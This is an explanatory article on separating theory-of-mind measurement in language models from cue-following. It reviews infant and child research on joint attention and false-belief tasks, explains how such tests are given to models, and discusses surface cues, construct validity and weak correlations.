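# Measuring theory of mind in language models separately from cue-following

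## Joint attention, theory of mind and two kinds of cue

Joint attention is sharing a focus of attention with another person, often by following their gaze or pointing finger. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Psychologists have tested both in infants and small children for decades, and researchers have recently begun giving versions of the same tests to language models.

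An example shows how following someone's attention differs from inferring their beliefs. Anna is about to go out and wants her key. She believes it is in the drawer, where she put it last night, but her brother borrowed it this morning and it is now in his coat pocket. On her way through the hall, she glances at a wooden box on the shelf. An onlooker can ask what Anna is attending to (the box), where she believes the key is (the drawer) and where it actually is (the coat). Getting one answer right does not guarantee getting the others right. An onlooker who saw the glance but didn't know about last night would identify the box, and might wrongly conclude that Anna expects to find her key there. Someone who was told about last night over the telephone would identify the drawer without seeing her eyes move. Because each question has a different answer, a mistake shows which questions the onlooker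 confused, which is useful when designing tests.

### Joint attention

Researchers agree that joint attention requires at least two parties to attend to the same thing in a coordinated way, but they disagree about what else it involves. Siposova and Carpenter, in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, observe that researchers have not settled what joint attention is after more than 40 years and hundreds of publications. They suspect that the term covers a cluster of skills rather than a single process. Graham, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting joint attention events in mother-infant dyads*, note that researchers have applied the term both to spectators in a stadium watching the same football match and to a child who follows her mother's gaze to a butterfly and then exchanges reactions to it with her.

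Both cases count as joint attention under a loose definition, such as the well-known short one that Perapoch Amadó (2025) quotes in *Who Leads and Who Follows*, "looking where someone else is looking". Stricter definitions require each party to be aware of sharing the focus, which includes the butterfly case but excludes most of the stadium crowd. This requirement matters because a loud bang will make two people turn at once even if neither has noticed the other, and an infant who looks back and forth between a toy and her mother may only be checking that her mother is still there.

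Awareness of sharing, however, is hard to observe. Graham and colleagues had 32 women watch short clips of infants looking at their mothers and classify each look as sharing, checking or merely reacting. The raters agreed poorly, and a significant majority sided with the infant's own mother in only 3 of 26 cases. The researchers concluded that anyone identifying joint attention should count observable behaviour and not try to judge the quality of a look.

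Salter and Carpenter (2025), in *The Developmental Origins of Joint Attention*, tested 25 infants every month from six to ten months of age. In one test, the experimenter sat facing the infant and used a hidden remote control to switch on a box of flashing lights without looking at it. An infant who looked from the lights to an adult's face, unprompted, scored 1. An infant who also smiled or made a sound about the lights while looking scored 2, which the researchers took as a real bid to share them. Across all the tests and a period of free play, 44% of the infants had made such a bid at six months. Counting looks without a smile or sound raises the figure for the same infants in the same sessions to 100%.

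Any age given for the emergence of joint attention therefore needs a definition. The traditional figure is 9 to 12 months, and some psychologists have described a sudden change at around nine months. Salter and Carpenter found no significant jump between any two consecutive months, although with a sample of 25 they could easily have missed a small one.

Psychologists also divide joint attention by who starts it. Responding to joint attention is following another's gaze, head turn or pointing to its target. Initiating joint attention is using gaze or gesture to direct another's attention to something. According to *Joint attention in autism*, a review by Qaraqe, Varghese and colleagues (2026), both forms are well developed in infants by nine months and keep improving into the second year, and the first signs of responding may appear as early as two to four months. Only responding has an obvious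 counterpart in models, which is cue-following, or using a signal such as eye direction to find what someone attends to. Cue-following involves no awareness of sharing attention, so a model that does it perfectly has shown joint attention only in the loosest sense.

The Early Social Communication Scales are a common instrument for scoring infants. An examiner plays with the infant for about half an hour, using toys and simple social games, and trained observers later code the video. To test responding to joint attention, the examiner looks and points at something near, such as a picture in a book, or far, such as a poster on the wall. The score is the percentage of trials on which the infant turns the right way. To measure initiating joint attention, the observers count low-level acts, which are looking back and forth between an object and the adult, and high-level acts, which are pointing,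 showing or giving. If the infant looks back and forth between the adult and a mechanical toy that has stopped, the observers code this as a request rather than an attempt to share.

Montagut-Asunción, D'Ocon-Giménez and Pastor-Cerezuela (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Joint Attention and Behavioral Request in Infancy*, used the scales with 55 infants in Valencia, though only 30 came to the last session. The averages were as follows:

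| Measure | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating, low level (number of acts) | 13.9 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Initiating, high level (number of acts) | 0.2 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Responding, near target (%) | 70.5 | 77.8 | 92.8 |
| Responding, far target (%) | 14.3 | 68.9 | 85.7 |

An eight-month-old looks back and forth about as often as a toddler, but hardly ever points and usually fails to follow a point across the room. Anyone who claims that "joint attention" does or does not go with some other ability has to say which of these behaviors they mean.

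### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind covers desires, intentions and emotions as well as beliefs, so no single test measures all of it. Researchers most often test belief attribution, which is working out what someone takes to be true, even when it is false.

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief test. *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* (Rhodes and Brandone, 2014) describes a version in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out to play. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The tester then asks the child where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who considers what Sally believes will choose the basket, while one who considers only what Sally wants and where the marble really is will choose the box. Sally's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could answer correctly just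 by reporting where the marble is.

Three-year-olds consistently fail this task, and *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports hundreds of replications of it and similar tasks. Children usually begin to pass at around four and pass reliably by five. *The medium helps the message* reports typical success rates on three false-belief tasks of 34% for three-year-olds, 57.4% for four-year-olds and 83.8% for five-year-olds. Researchers have long taken passing as the sign that a child has a full theory of mind. But Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, discuss the finding that children who have begun to pass the false-belief test then start to fail control versions in which the character's belief is true.

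How a child answers also matters. Infants of 13 months look longer when a character acts on information that she should not have. Some psychologists interpret this as early belief attribution, and others as the result of simpler rules. Rhodes and Brandone tested older children. They told 47 three-year-olds to open one of two doors, each with its own box beside it, for an experimenter who would come back for her toy. In the false-belief condition, the children helped move the toy to the other box while she was out. Their choice of door took her false belief into account, but their spoken or pointed answers did not when someone asked where she thought the toy was.

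A single pass or fail is a coarse result, so researchers also use a graded scale, a series of short tasks in order of difficulty. Children generally come to understand first that people act on their own desires, then that people act on their own beliefs, then that people know only what they have been in a position to see or hear (their perceptual access), and last that people with misleading access can hold false beliefs. A child's score is the number of steps passed. The perceptual access step is the closest to joint attention, since a child needs some grasp of what others can see to pass it. Parent questionnaires don't use a staged scene. Instead, a parent rates how well statements about everyday behaviour describe the child, for instance whether the child talks about what other people think. Questionnaires cover more of ordinary life than one story about a marble, but they depend on what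 the parent notices.

### Giving the tests to a model

Because a language model can't point or look at things, researchers mainly use two methods to get an answer from it. They ask it a question and score the reply, or they give it an unfinished sentence and compare the probabilities it assigns to two possible endings.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, took the unfinished-sentence route with GPT-3. In one of their stories Sean puts a book in a box and Anna later moves it to a basket. In the true-belief version Sean watches her do it; in the false-belief version he is in the kitchen. The passage then breaks off in the middle of a sentence about where Sean thinks the book is, or where he goes to get it. The researchers read off the probability of "box", the start location, and of "basket", the end location, and computed

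log-odds = log p(start) − log p(end).

Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. The log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1, so the model counts as having chosen the box. That is correct if Sean was in the kitchen and wrong if he was watching. The test needs its true-belief half because a model that always preferred the start location would get every false-belief passage right. It would get every true-belief passage wrong, and so score 50% overall.

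Log-odds also allow a less strict criterion than accuracy. If they are reliably lower when Sean has watched the move than when he has not, the model is sensitive to what Sean knows, even if it prefers the box in both cases. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the same 192 passages through 41 models with downloadable weights, all small by the standards of 2026. Fourteen were sensitive in this sense. Average accuracy across the 41 was 56.4%, not far above guessing, and the best model reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the people in the earlier study. A weakness of the human figure is that it excludes the many participants who failed comprehension questions about the story.

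Question answering looks more like an ordinary exam. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) gave each model the story, the question and the answer choices as one string of text ending in "Answer:". It also used the probabilities of the choices, which avoided sampling many replies. When a model returns only text, the tester can't see these probabilities and has to score what the model writes. The two methods can disagree, for the same reason that a three-year-old's choice of door can disagree with her words, so it is worth checking which method produced a reported score.

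Researchers can give a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, a test much closer to the infant's. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, took 1,360 photographs of a person at a table looking at one of two to four objects. They showed each model every photograph with a multiple-choice question about which object the person was looking at, with the options in random order. They used 16 wordings of the prompt, for 21,760 trials per model, so that the results would not depend on one phrasing. In some photographs the person's head and eyes pointed at the same object. In others he kept his head still and moved only his eyes, so a model could not find the target from the head alone.

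These photographs contain no story, and nothing in them depends on what the man at the table believes. The story of Sean and the book, in turn, doesn't require anyone to work out where someone is looking.

### Two meanings of "cue"

Researchers use the word "cue" for two unrelated things, and much confusion follows from running them together.

An attention cue, such as eye direction, head direction or pointing, signals what a person is attending to. It need not be a deliberate message. In an experiment with adults reported in *A competitive edge* (Blackie, Islam and colleagues, 2025), an actor indicated one of two cups either by pointing at it and glancing between the cup and the camera, or by absently holding out a phone toward it.

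A surface cue is a feature of a test item, such as a verb or a familiar plot, that points to the answer without any reasoning about minds. It is a flaw in the item. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens. Anna's key has the same defect, since plenty of people keep keys in a drawer. Word order can do it as well. GPT-3 leaned towards the start location whenever the passage mentioned that location first, and Trott and colleagues had to balance the order across their passages to stop this from distorting the result. (They also call the closing phrase, "thinks the book is in" or "goes to get the book from", a "knowledge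 cue". It tells the reader nothing about what Sean saw, so if it tilts the answer it is a surface cue.)

"The model relies on cues" can be praise or criticism, depending on the kind of cue. Testers hope a model will make good use of attention cues, whereas surface cues can let it pass the test without the ability being measured.

The distinction between the two kinds of cue is less clear for head direction. It is an attention cue, and people use it sensibly when they cannot see the eyes. But if everyone in a set of photographs faces what they are looking at, a model can score well on "gaze" without using the eyes at all. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many tests built from internet images have this problem. Head direction is still evidence about the person, so it does not become a surface cue, but the "gaze" score no longer measures whether the model can follow the eyes.

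A model that takes only text receives a description of an attention cue, not the cue itself. An onlooker in Anna's hall has to find her eyes, judge their direction and follow the line to one of several objects. The writer of "Anna looks at the box" has already put the result into words, so a reader only has to identify the object of the verb. A written test can therefore examine what a model concludes from the fact that Anna looked at the box, but not whether the model could have found out that she did. Even a perfect score on written stories is not direct evidence of cue-following from images.

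Putting a scene into words also adds cues about what matters. Hu and colleagues point out that children originally watched these stories acted out with dolls or puppets, and could attend to whatever they liked. In a written version, the writer chooses which details to mention, and readers tend to assume there was a reason for each choice. Someone in the hall would see Anna's glance at the box as one of many small movements, while someone reading about it would tend to take it as a hint.

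### What a score is a score of

In psychology, a construct is the capacity that a tester wants to measure, as distinct from the test score. Convergent validity is evidence that different tests of one construct agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that tests of different constructs do not agree so closely that they measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies these ideas to language models: scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they correlate with scores on tests of something else.

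Two good false-belief tests should rank a set of models in roughly the same order, and so should two good gaze tests. If belief attribution and cue-following are distinct constructs, a false-belief test and a gaze test should agree less well than either pair. Researchers can't safely assume any of this from the names of the tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed with each other as strongly as benchmarks with the same label.

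The question is whether a model's score on belief questions is evidence about its ability to follow attention cues, or vice versa. Studies of people are the obvious precedent, and some find that the two abilities go together while others find that they don't.

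## Do joint attention and theory of mind go together in people?

Psychologists use "go together" for at least four kinds of finding, and the answer depends on which is meant. People who are sharing a focus may also be thinking about each other's minds at that moment. Children who are good at joint attention may tend to be good at theory of mind. One ability may reliably appear before the other in development. Some groups, such as autistic children, may have trouble with both.

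Joint attention could develop before theory of mind, its early development could predict good theory of mind later, and people could use it to work out what others think. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, children get their first teeth before they learn to count, but that doesn't mean early teethers become good at counting or that counting depends on teeth.

### At the same moment

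The clearest finding that joint attention and theory of mind can occur independently comes from adults. In *The relationship between joint attention and theory of mind in neurotypical adults*, Shaw and colleagues (2017) studied 20 pairs of adults who reported no history of psychiatric illness or neurodevelopmental disorder. Each pair did a task that encouraged them to communicate without words and to think about each other's minds. Joint attention arose in 17 of the 20 pairs. The participants reported what they were thinking during the task, and the researchers compared thoughts from episodes of joint attention with thoughts from the rest of the session. They concluded that in adults the two "may occur independently".

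They adapted their method from *Theory of Mind experience sampling in typical adults* (Bryant, Coffey and colleagues, 2013), in which 30 adults carried a handheld device for ten hours. The device prompted them about 30 times, at irregular moments, to classify their current thought as being about an action, a mental state or something else.

This method only picks up thoughts that people notice having, and someone may keep track of what a partner has and hasn't seen without being aware of it. Twenty pairs is also a small sample for showing that there is no difference. Finally, the participants were adults with decades of practice, and skills that work separately in adults may still have depended on each other when those adults were learning them.

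Two experiments with infants suggest, by contrast, that joint attention and theory of mind do go together. Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) had an adult and a 14-month-old look at two toys together, one after the other. The adult then left the room, and the infant and an assistant played with a third toy. When the adult came back, she faced all three toys and said excitedly, "Look! Can you give it to me?" The infants gave her the third toy, which was new to her. In the other experiment, the adult shared the first two toys with the assistant while the infant looked on, and the infants did not give her the new toy when she asked.

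In both experiments the adult had shared the same number of toys with somebody, but the infant had taken part in the sharing in only one of them. So at 14 months, infants seem to learn something about what another person knows by taking part in joint attention that they don't learn by watching it. The effect appeared only later, when the adult made her request. Sampling people's thoughts during the episode, as Shaw and colleagues did, could easily miss an effect like this.

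*No signs of automatic perspective-taking or its modulation by joint attention* reports experiments that varied joint attention directly in three-year-olds. Children watched on a touch screen as an object was placed in a sandbox and then moved to another spot in it. A second person was absent for the first placement, merely present, or attending to the object jointly with the child. Only the child saw the move. If children automatically take on another person's outdated view, they should search a little too close to the first location, and joint attention might strengthen this bias. The researchers found no sign of either effect, even after they had the other person return to the scene to make the bias more likely. This is weak evidence that joint attention and theory of mind are independent, because the task detected no automatic perspective-taking in any condition, which left no effect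 for joint attention to strengthen.

### Across individuals

Most of the evidence is about differences between children. Researchers typically measure joint attention in infants, then test the same children's theory of mind a few years later.

Brandone and Stout (2023), in *The Origins of Theory of Mind in Infant Social Cognition*, followed 116 infants in the United States. When the infants were 8 to 12 months old, the researchers tested how well each one responded to joint attention, initiated it and understood intentional action. When the children were 37 to 45 months old, their parents filled in the Children's Social Understanding Scale. This questionnaire has 42 items, according to *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, and covers understanding of beliefs, knowledge, perception, desires, intentions and emotions. Infants who had tried more often to initiate joint attention, by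 looking back and forth or gesturing, later received better ratings. Neither responding to joint attention nor understanding intentional action significantly predicted the ratings.

Responding to joint attention is the human counterpart of cue-following, so the null result is worth examining more closely. Other researchers have found that responding predicts later theory of mind, though they measured it differently.

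*Connecting the dots from infancy to childhood* (Brooks and Meltzoff, 2015) followed the same children at three ages. At 10.5 months, each infant sat on a parent's lap while an experimenter made eye contact and then turned to look at a toy at the side of the room. She turned her head as well as her eyes, so the score does not measure eye-following alone, though the same researchers had earlier found that infants of about this age do not turn if the adult's eyes are closed. At two and a half, parents ticked the words their child knew on a long list. The children knew an average of about ten mental-state words, such as "want", "think" and "sad", and about 130 others, according to *From Understanding Eyes to Understanding Minds*, an article by the researchers' institute, I-LABS. At four and a half, the children took a standard set of theory-of-mind tasks.

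Infants who followed gaze more later used more mental-state words, and toddlers who used more of these words did better on the theory-of-mind tasks. Both links held after the researchers controlled for general language, the mother's education and attention to things other than people.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the null result. Brooks and Meltzoff describe a link with two stages, from gaze following to mental-state words and from those words to theory of mind. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation at each stage were 0.4 and nothing else connected gaze following to theory of mind. The two would then correlate at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A study that measured only gaze following and theory of mind could easily miss a correlation of that size.

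In *Naturalistic Joint Attention and Theory of Mind in Children with ASD*, Tecoulesco and Naigles recorded 22 typically developing toddlers and 20 autistic toddlers playing with a parent in three half-hour sessions. They counted a response each time the child joined in joint attention that the parent had started. About three years later, the children who had responded more did better on two false-belief tasks, after controlling for early cognitive ability. *The Relation Between Early Joint Attention Responding and Later Theory of Mind*, from Vanderbilt University, compared responding at 12 months with theory of mind at 60 months. In younger siblings of autistic children, the two correlated once the analysis controlled for how much language the children understood.

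Age may explain part of the disagreement. The scores from Valencia showed that infants improve quickly at following a cue to a far target, so a single test between 8 and 12 months will partly measure how old the infant is. The outcome measures also differed, since Brandone and Stout relied on parents' ratings while the researchers who used false-belief tasks scored the children's own answers.

The evidence on pointing is clearer. Psychologists distinguish declarative pointing, which a child uses to share interest in something, from imperative pointing, which a child uses to ask for it. *Declarative joint attention as a foundation of theory of mind* (Sodian and Kristen-Antonow, 2015) reports on 83 children assessed repeatedly from 12 to 50 months. Declarative pointing predicted success at false-belief tasks at 50 months, and imperative pointing did not. The link remained after the researchers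 controlled for gender and language ability. Both kinds of pointing involve extending an arm to direct an adult to an object, so general sociability or motor development does not obviously explain the difference.

Findings differ on the role of language. Sodian, Kristen-Antonow and Kloo point out in *How Does Children's Theory of Mind Become Explicit?* that in the pointing study a direct path ran from joint attention to false-belief understanding, independent of mental-state language, whereas in the gaze-following study the path ran through mental-state language. Their review also covers a 2008 study of 42 children by Nelson, Adamson and Bakeman. Toddlers who spent more time in coordinated joint engagement with their mothers at 18 to 21 months had higher false-belief scores as preschoolers, independent of language comprehension. Charman and colleagues had reported a broadly similar link in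 2000, from only 13 children.

The longitudinal results look like this:

| Researchers | Joint attention measure | Theory-of-mind measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandone and Stout | Initiating, 8–12 months | Parent questionnaire, 37–45 months | Predicted it |
| Brandone and Stout | Responding, 8–12 months | Parent questionnaire, 37–45 months | No significant link |
| Sodian and Kristen-Antonow | Declarative pointing, 12 months | False-belief tasks, 50 months | Predicted it |
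| Sodian and Kristen-Antonow | Imperative pointing | False-belief tasks, 50 months | Did not predict it |
| Brooks and Meltzoff | Gaze following, 10.5 months | Set of tasks, 4.5 years | Linked through mental-state words |
| Tecoulesco and Naigles | Responding during play, as toddlers | Two false-belief tasks, about three years later | Positively related |
| Vanderbilt University study | Responding, 12 months | Theory of mind, 60 months | Correlated in siblings of autistic children |

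Cochet, Jover and colleagues (2016), in *Relationships between declarative pointing and theory of mind abilities*, further divided declarative pointing into expressive pointing, which shares an interest, and informative pointing, which helps someone who lacks information. They tested 30 French children aged three to four, measuring pointing and theory of mind over the same ten days. To test expressive pointing, the experimenter used a hidden remote control to start a silent cartoon on a screen behind her and waited to see whether the child would point it out. To test informative pointing, she pretended that she couldn't find a toy, such as one of a set of Russian dolls, that the child could see. The children also took a five-step theory-of-mind scale.

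Theory of mind correlated with informative pointing (r = 0.41) but not with expressive pointing (r = −0.11). A closer link with informative pointing makes sense, because the child has to notice that the adult doesn't know where the doll is. But the difference could also arise because 14 of the 27 children in this analysis pointed on all five expressive trials, and a test on which half the children get full marks can't separate them well enough to correlate strongly with anything. The sample is also so small that the plausible ranges for the two correlations overlap, with the first running from just above zero to nearly 0.7 and the second reaching nearly 0.3.

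### What a weak correlation can mean

The correlations in this field tend to be modest. Brink, Lane and Wellman (2015), in *Developmental pathways for social understanding*, watched mothers and their 10- to 12-month-old infants play. They also repeatedly showed each infant a person looking happily at one of two objects, and measured how quickly the infant lost interest. They treat a fast loss of interest as a sign that the infant has made sense of the action. Joint attention during play correlated with this measure at 0.24, with age controlled, so each score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Infants' attention to objects during play did not correlate with it (r = −0.04).

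It is tempting to conclude from a figure like 0.24 that the two abilities have little to do with each other. But noisy tests also produce weak correlations. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects stable differences between the people tested, as opposed to luck, tiredness or a dog barking outside. Unreliable tests shrink a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

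Suppose a joint attention test with a reliability of 0.5 correlates at 0.20 with a theory-of-mind test with a reliability of 0.6. The square root of 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.5477, and dividing 0.20 by 0.5477 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.37 between the abilities themselves. Two tests this unreliable would be expected to correlate at only about 0.55 even if they measured exactly the same thing, so the observed 0.20 should be compared with 0.55 rather than with 1.

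The corrected correlation is still uncertain. In a sample of 116 children, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with values from about 0.02 to 0.37. Dividing both ends by 0.5477 gives a range from 0.03 to 0.67, so the relationship could be very weak or strong. The correction also requires accurate reliabilities. Researchers often report agreement between two people coding the same video, but this doesn't measure whether an infant would behave the same way the next week.

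Small samples can also produce contradictory findings even if no one made a mistake. If the true correlation between two sets of scores is 0.20, a study of 116 children will find a statistically significant correlation a little more than half the time, and a study of 42 children only about a quarter of the time. With 42 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be significant, so studies of that size that find a significant correlation will overestimate it. This could explain some of the disagreement about responding to joint attention.

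Theory-of-mind tests also often disagree with one another. According to Sodian and colleagues, one team gave 14- to 18-month-olds tests of intentions, desires, true beliefs and false beliefs, and only one of the six possible pairs of tests correlated. Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, compared infants' scores with the same children's scores years later. In one experiment, they tested false-belief and intention understanding at 14 or 18 months by how long the infants looked at unexpected actions, and found no link with false-belief tests at four or five. In another, they gave 18-month-olds interactive tasks and found no association with theory of mind at five. Other researchers have had trouble replicating some of the infant tests. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*,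 and Hayward and Homer (2017) also found poor agreement among tests in older participants.

The results from Cochet and colleagues show what this does to an argument about separate abilities. Besides the five-step scale, they gave parents a questionnaire with one half about theory of mind and another about social habits that don't require it, such as saying please and thank you. Some of the correlations were:

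| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind questionnaire and social-habits questionnaire | 0.62 |
| Theory-of-mind questionnaire and theory-of-mind tasks | 0.48 |
| Informative pointing and theory-of-mind tasks | 0.41 |
| Informative pointing and theory-of-mind questionnaire | 0.31 |

The theory-of-mind questionnaire correlated more strongly with a questionnaire about manners than with theory-of-mind tasks, presumably in part because the same parent filled in both questionnaires. A parent who thinks well of a child may rate the child generously on both, and this kind of error inflates a correlation, whereas random error would shrink it. Pointing correlated with the theory-of-mind tasks almost as strongly as the theory-of-mind questionnaire did. Thirty children are too few to rank these correlations with confidence, but this sample shows no sharp boundary between theory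 of mind and joint attention.

*Reduced Alternating Gaze During Social Interaction in Infancy* (Thorup, Nyström and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that joint attention also involves more than one skill, because initiating it and responding to it are partly different processes. Infants' scores on each skill are more closely related to their later scores on the same skill than to their scores on the other skill at the time. Some evidence suggests that responding depends mainly on a brain system for involuntary attention, and initiating on a later-developing system for voluntary attention. Only initiating seems to involve brain areas associated with reward.

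Initiating joint attention may itself involve separate skills. Thorup and colleagues describe a study of autistic children aged two to seven in which initiating through eye contact was unrelated to initiating through gestures. In their own study, however, infants who looked back and forth less at 10 months also showed and pointed less at 18 months. They suggest that by age two or later, gestures and speech may have partly replaced looking back and forth as ways to start joint attention.

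"Joint attention" and "theory of mind" are both broad terms, so a low correlation between them may only mean that a researcher picked two behaviours that are only weakly related. Finding out would require several tests of each.

### In order of development

Researchers disagree less about the order in which the two abilities develop than about how they correlate. By the usual estimates, children develop joint attention about three years before they pass false-belief tests, though the gap is smaller if infants already understand something about beliefs.

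The order in which joint attention and theory of mind develop is weak evidence that one leads to the other, so psychologists have looked for a route between them. *Neural substrates of shared visual experiences* describes a proposal that infants first represent a three-way relation, "you and I are attending to this", and that conversation later turns this into an explicit idea of what someone thinks. Brooks and Meltzoff's findings fit that account, because mental-state words appear after gaze following and before theory of mind, and link the two statistically.

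Joint attention could also come before theory of mind because the two have a common cause. Sodian and colleagues describe research in which mothers who were more emotionally available to their infants at seven months had children with better theory of mind at four years. This seemed to be partly because these mothers talked more about thinking and knowing when the children were two. These mothers might also spend more time in joint attention with their infants. If so, joint attention could predict theory of mind without contributing to it. Researchers can control for factors such as the mother's education, but they can't randomly assign infants to mothers.

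In the interactive experiment by Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, infants' performance on belief and knowledge tasks at 18 months predicted neither a later theory-of-mind scale nor parents' answers to the Children's Social Understanding Scale. In the study by Brandone and Stout, initiating joint attention did predict answers to that questionnaire. This is odd if later theory of mind simply grows out of an infant version of itself, because tests of the infant version should then be the best predictors. The two studies differed in the children's ages and in sample size, so the comparison isn't a fair one. Still, a measure that doesn't look like a test of theory of mind can evidently predict it, and may do so where more obvious tests fail.

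However, Sodian and colleagues report that in their own long-term study, infants' scores at 18 months did predict false-belief understanding from ages four to six, independent of verbal IQ. The task tested whether the infants looked in advance to where a mistaken person would go. The researchers describe theirs as the only long-term study to have found such correlations.

### Across groups

Autism is the usual example of difficulties with joint attention and theory of mind occurring together. Many autistic children engage less in joint attention, and many do badly on false-belief tests. These might be different children, though, so researchers have to measure both abilities in the same children to learn how they are connected.

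Tecoulesco and Naigles measured both joint attention and theory of mind. They matched their autistic and typically developing toddlers on how much language they understood at the first visit, so the autistic children were about a year older (33 months on average, compared with 20). Averaged over the three visits, the groups did not differ in any type of joint attention. About three years later, the typically developing children answered 89% of the false-belief questions correctly and the autistic children 49%.

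Thus two groups with similar joint attention later had very different theory-of-mind scores, even though children who responded more to joint attention did better across the whole sample. Responding may help children in both groups, while a difference in language could well explain the gap between the groups. They started with similar language scores, but the autistic children had fallen well behind by the time of the false-belief tests, which rely heavily on language. The autistic children's theory-of-mind scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so a general claim that autistic children lack theory of mind would describe few of them.

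In autism, difficulties with initiating joint attention tend to be more severe and last longer than difficulties with responding to it. Thorup and colleagues found a difference in initiating at 10 months. Infants with an autistic older sibling (51 infants) looked back and forth between an adult and a flashing lamp less than infants without one (16 infants). Neither a general lack of interest in people nor slowness in looking away from things explained the difference. An autistic child might therefore follow a pointing finger well but seldom point at anything herself, and tests of responding alone would not detect her difficulty.

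Measuring joint attention and theory of mind at the same age is awkward because the tests suit different ages. In *Dynamical methods for evaluating the time-dependent unfolding of social coordination*, autistic children took tests of both, but the joint attention tasks had to be adapted from the Early Social Communication Scales, which were designed for children of 8 to 30 months.

Deaf children who learn to sign late, usually because their hearing parents don't sign, also tend to pass theory-of-mind tests late. The usual explanation is that they miss out on conversation about what people think and want. Psychologists attribute the delay in autism more to neurological causes. The delay in deaf children has been shrinking, but hasn't disappeared, as more of them receive cochlear implants very young.

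If late-signing deaf children had ordinary joint attention as infants, their delay in theory of mind would show that joint attention is not enough for theory of mind without language. Showing this requires scores for both abilities from the same children, because sharing attention may also be harder for a deaf infant, who has to look away from a toy to see a parent sign about it.

### Continuity and separation

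The strongest argument for continuity between joint attention and theory of mind comes from Michael Tomasello's theory of shared intentionality. *Sharing Experiences in Infancy* (Moll, Pueschel and colleagues, 2021) explains that, on this theory, infants of 9 to 12 months begin to understand that another person is attending to something and means them to attend to it too. Joint attention then has two levels, a shared focus and each person's own view of it. A child who is used to two views of one toy has begun to grasp that two people can understand the same situation differently. Understanding false belief would then be a harder case of something the child has been doing for years, with conversation supplying many more examples of differing views.

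Peter Mundy's account relies less on early insight and more on practice. In *Attention, Joint Attention, and Social Cognition*, Mundy and Newell (2007) describe joint attention as processing information about one's own attention and another person's at the same time, which requires brain systems for attention to work together. They think practicing this is a major contributor to infants' later social understanding. On this view, infants need not understand much about minds when they start.

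Both accounts predict a link between joint attention and later theory of mind, even after researchers control for general ability, and the pointing study fits this prediction well. The evidence fits some rival theories less well. Sodian and colleagues note that if infants' apparent mind-reading were only a response to colours, shapes and movements, their scores should not predict theory of mind years later.

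However, one finding from the pointing study fits poorly with a simple version of continuity. The obvious intermediate step between sharing attention and understanding beliefs is knowing what another person can and can't see. Sodian and Kristen-Antonow found that this ability was related to joint attention but did not account for the link between joint attention and false-belief understanding.

Several findings support treating joint attention and theory of mind as separate, but none is decisive. Adults may share attention without thinking about minds. Pointing to request something doesn't predict later false-belief understanding. Children with similar joint attention can differ greatly in theory of mind. *Developmental Trajectories and Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention* also mentions a long-running dispute over whether joint attention depends mainly on social understanding or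 on learned associations. An infant might learn to turn where her mother turns because interesting things tend to be there. She could then score well on responding to joint attention without any idea of what her mother sees.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that joint attention and theory of mind are one capacity. But the two do seem to be related, since several studies have found that particular forms of joint attention predict later theory of mind beyond what language or general ability would explain. The findings best fit the view that some forms of joint attention, especially initiating it and pointing to share interest, are precursors of theory of mind. A precursor can predict a later capacity without being the same capacity, just as knowing the mental-state word "think" at two and a half predicts theory of mind at four and a half.

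This precedent applies less well to language models. In children, the connection develops over about three years in which the same child points at things, follows other people's gaze and talks with them about what they want and think. A language model learns mental-state words from text, and it can learn many of them without ever following anyone's gaze.

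## Why a correct prediction does not prove belief attribution

Sean put a book in a box, and Anna moved it to a basket while he was in the kitchen. Someone could predict that Sean will look in the box by working out what he believes, or by following the rule that people look for a thing where it was when they last faced it. Psychologists call this a behaviour rule, a learned link between observable circumstances and actions that predicts behaviour without representing a mental state. The rule also gives the right answer in true-belief stories, where Sean watches the move, so those stories can expose a model that always chooses the start location but not one that follows this rule.

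This complicates any comparison between belief attribution and cue-following. In a filmed version of the story, an onlooker who relies on the rule has to follow a cue, which is the direction Sean was facing when the book moved. Scores on the film and on a gaze test could therefore correlate even if none of the people or models taking them attributed a belief to anyone.

### The logical problem

Psychologists faced this difficulty when studying chimpanzees. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, it was already clear by 1997 that great apes could use behavioural cues to predict what others would do, but not whether they understood the mental states involved. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues argued that the usual experiments could not settle this question, even in principle.

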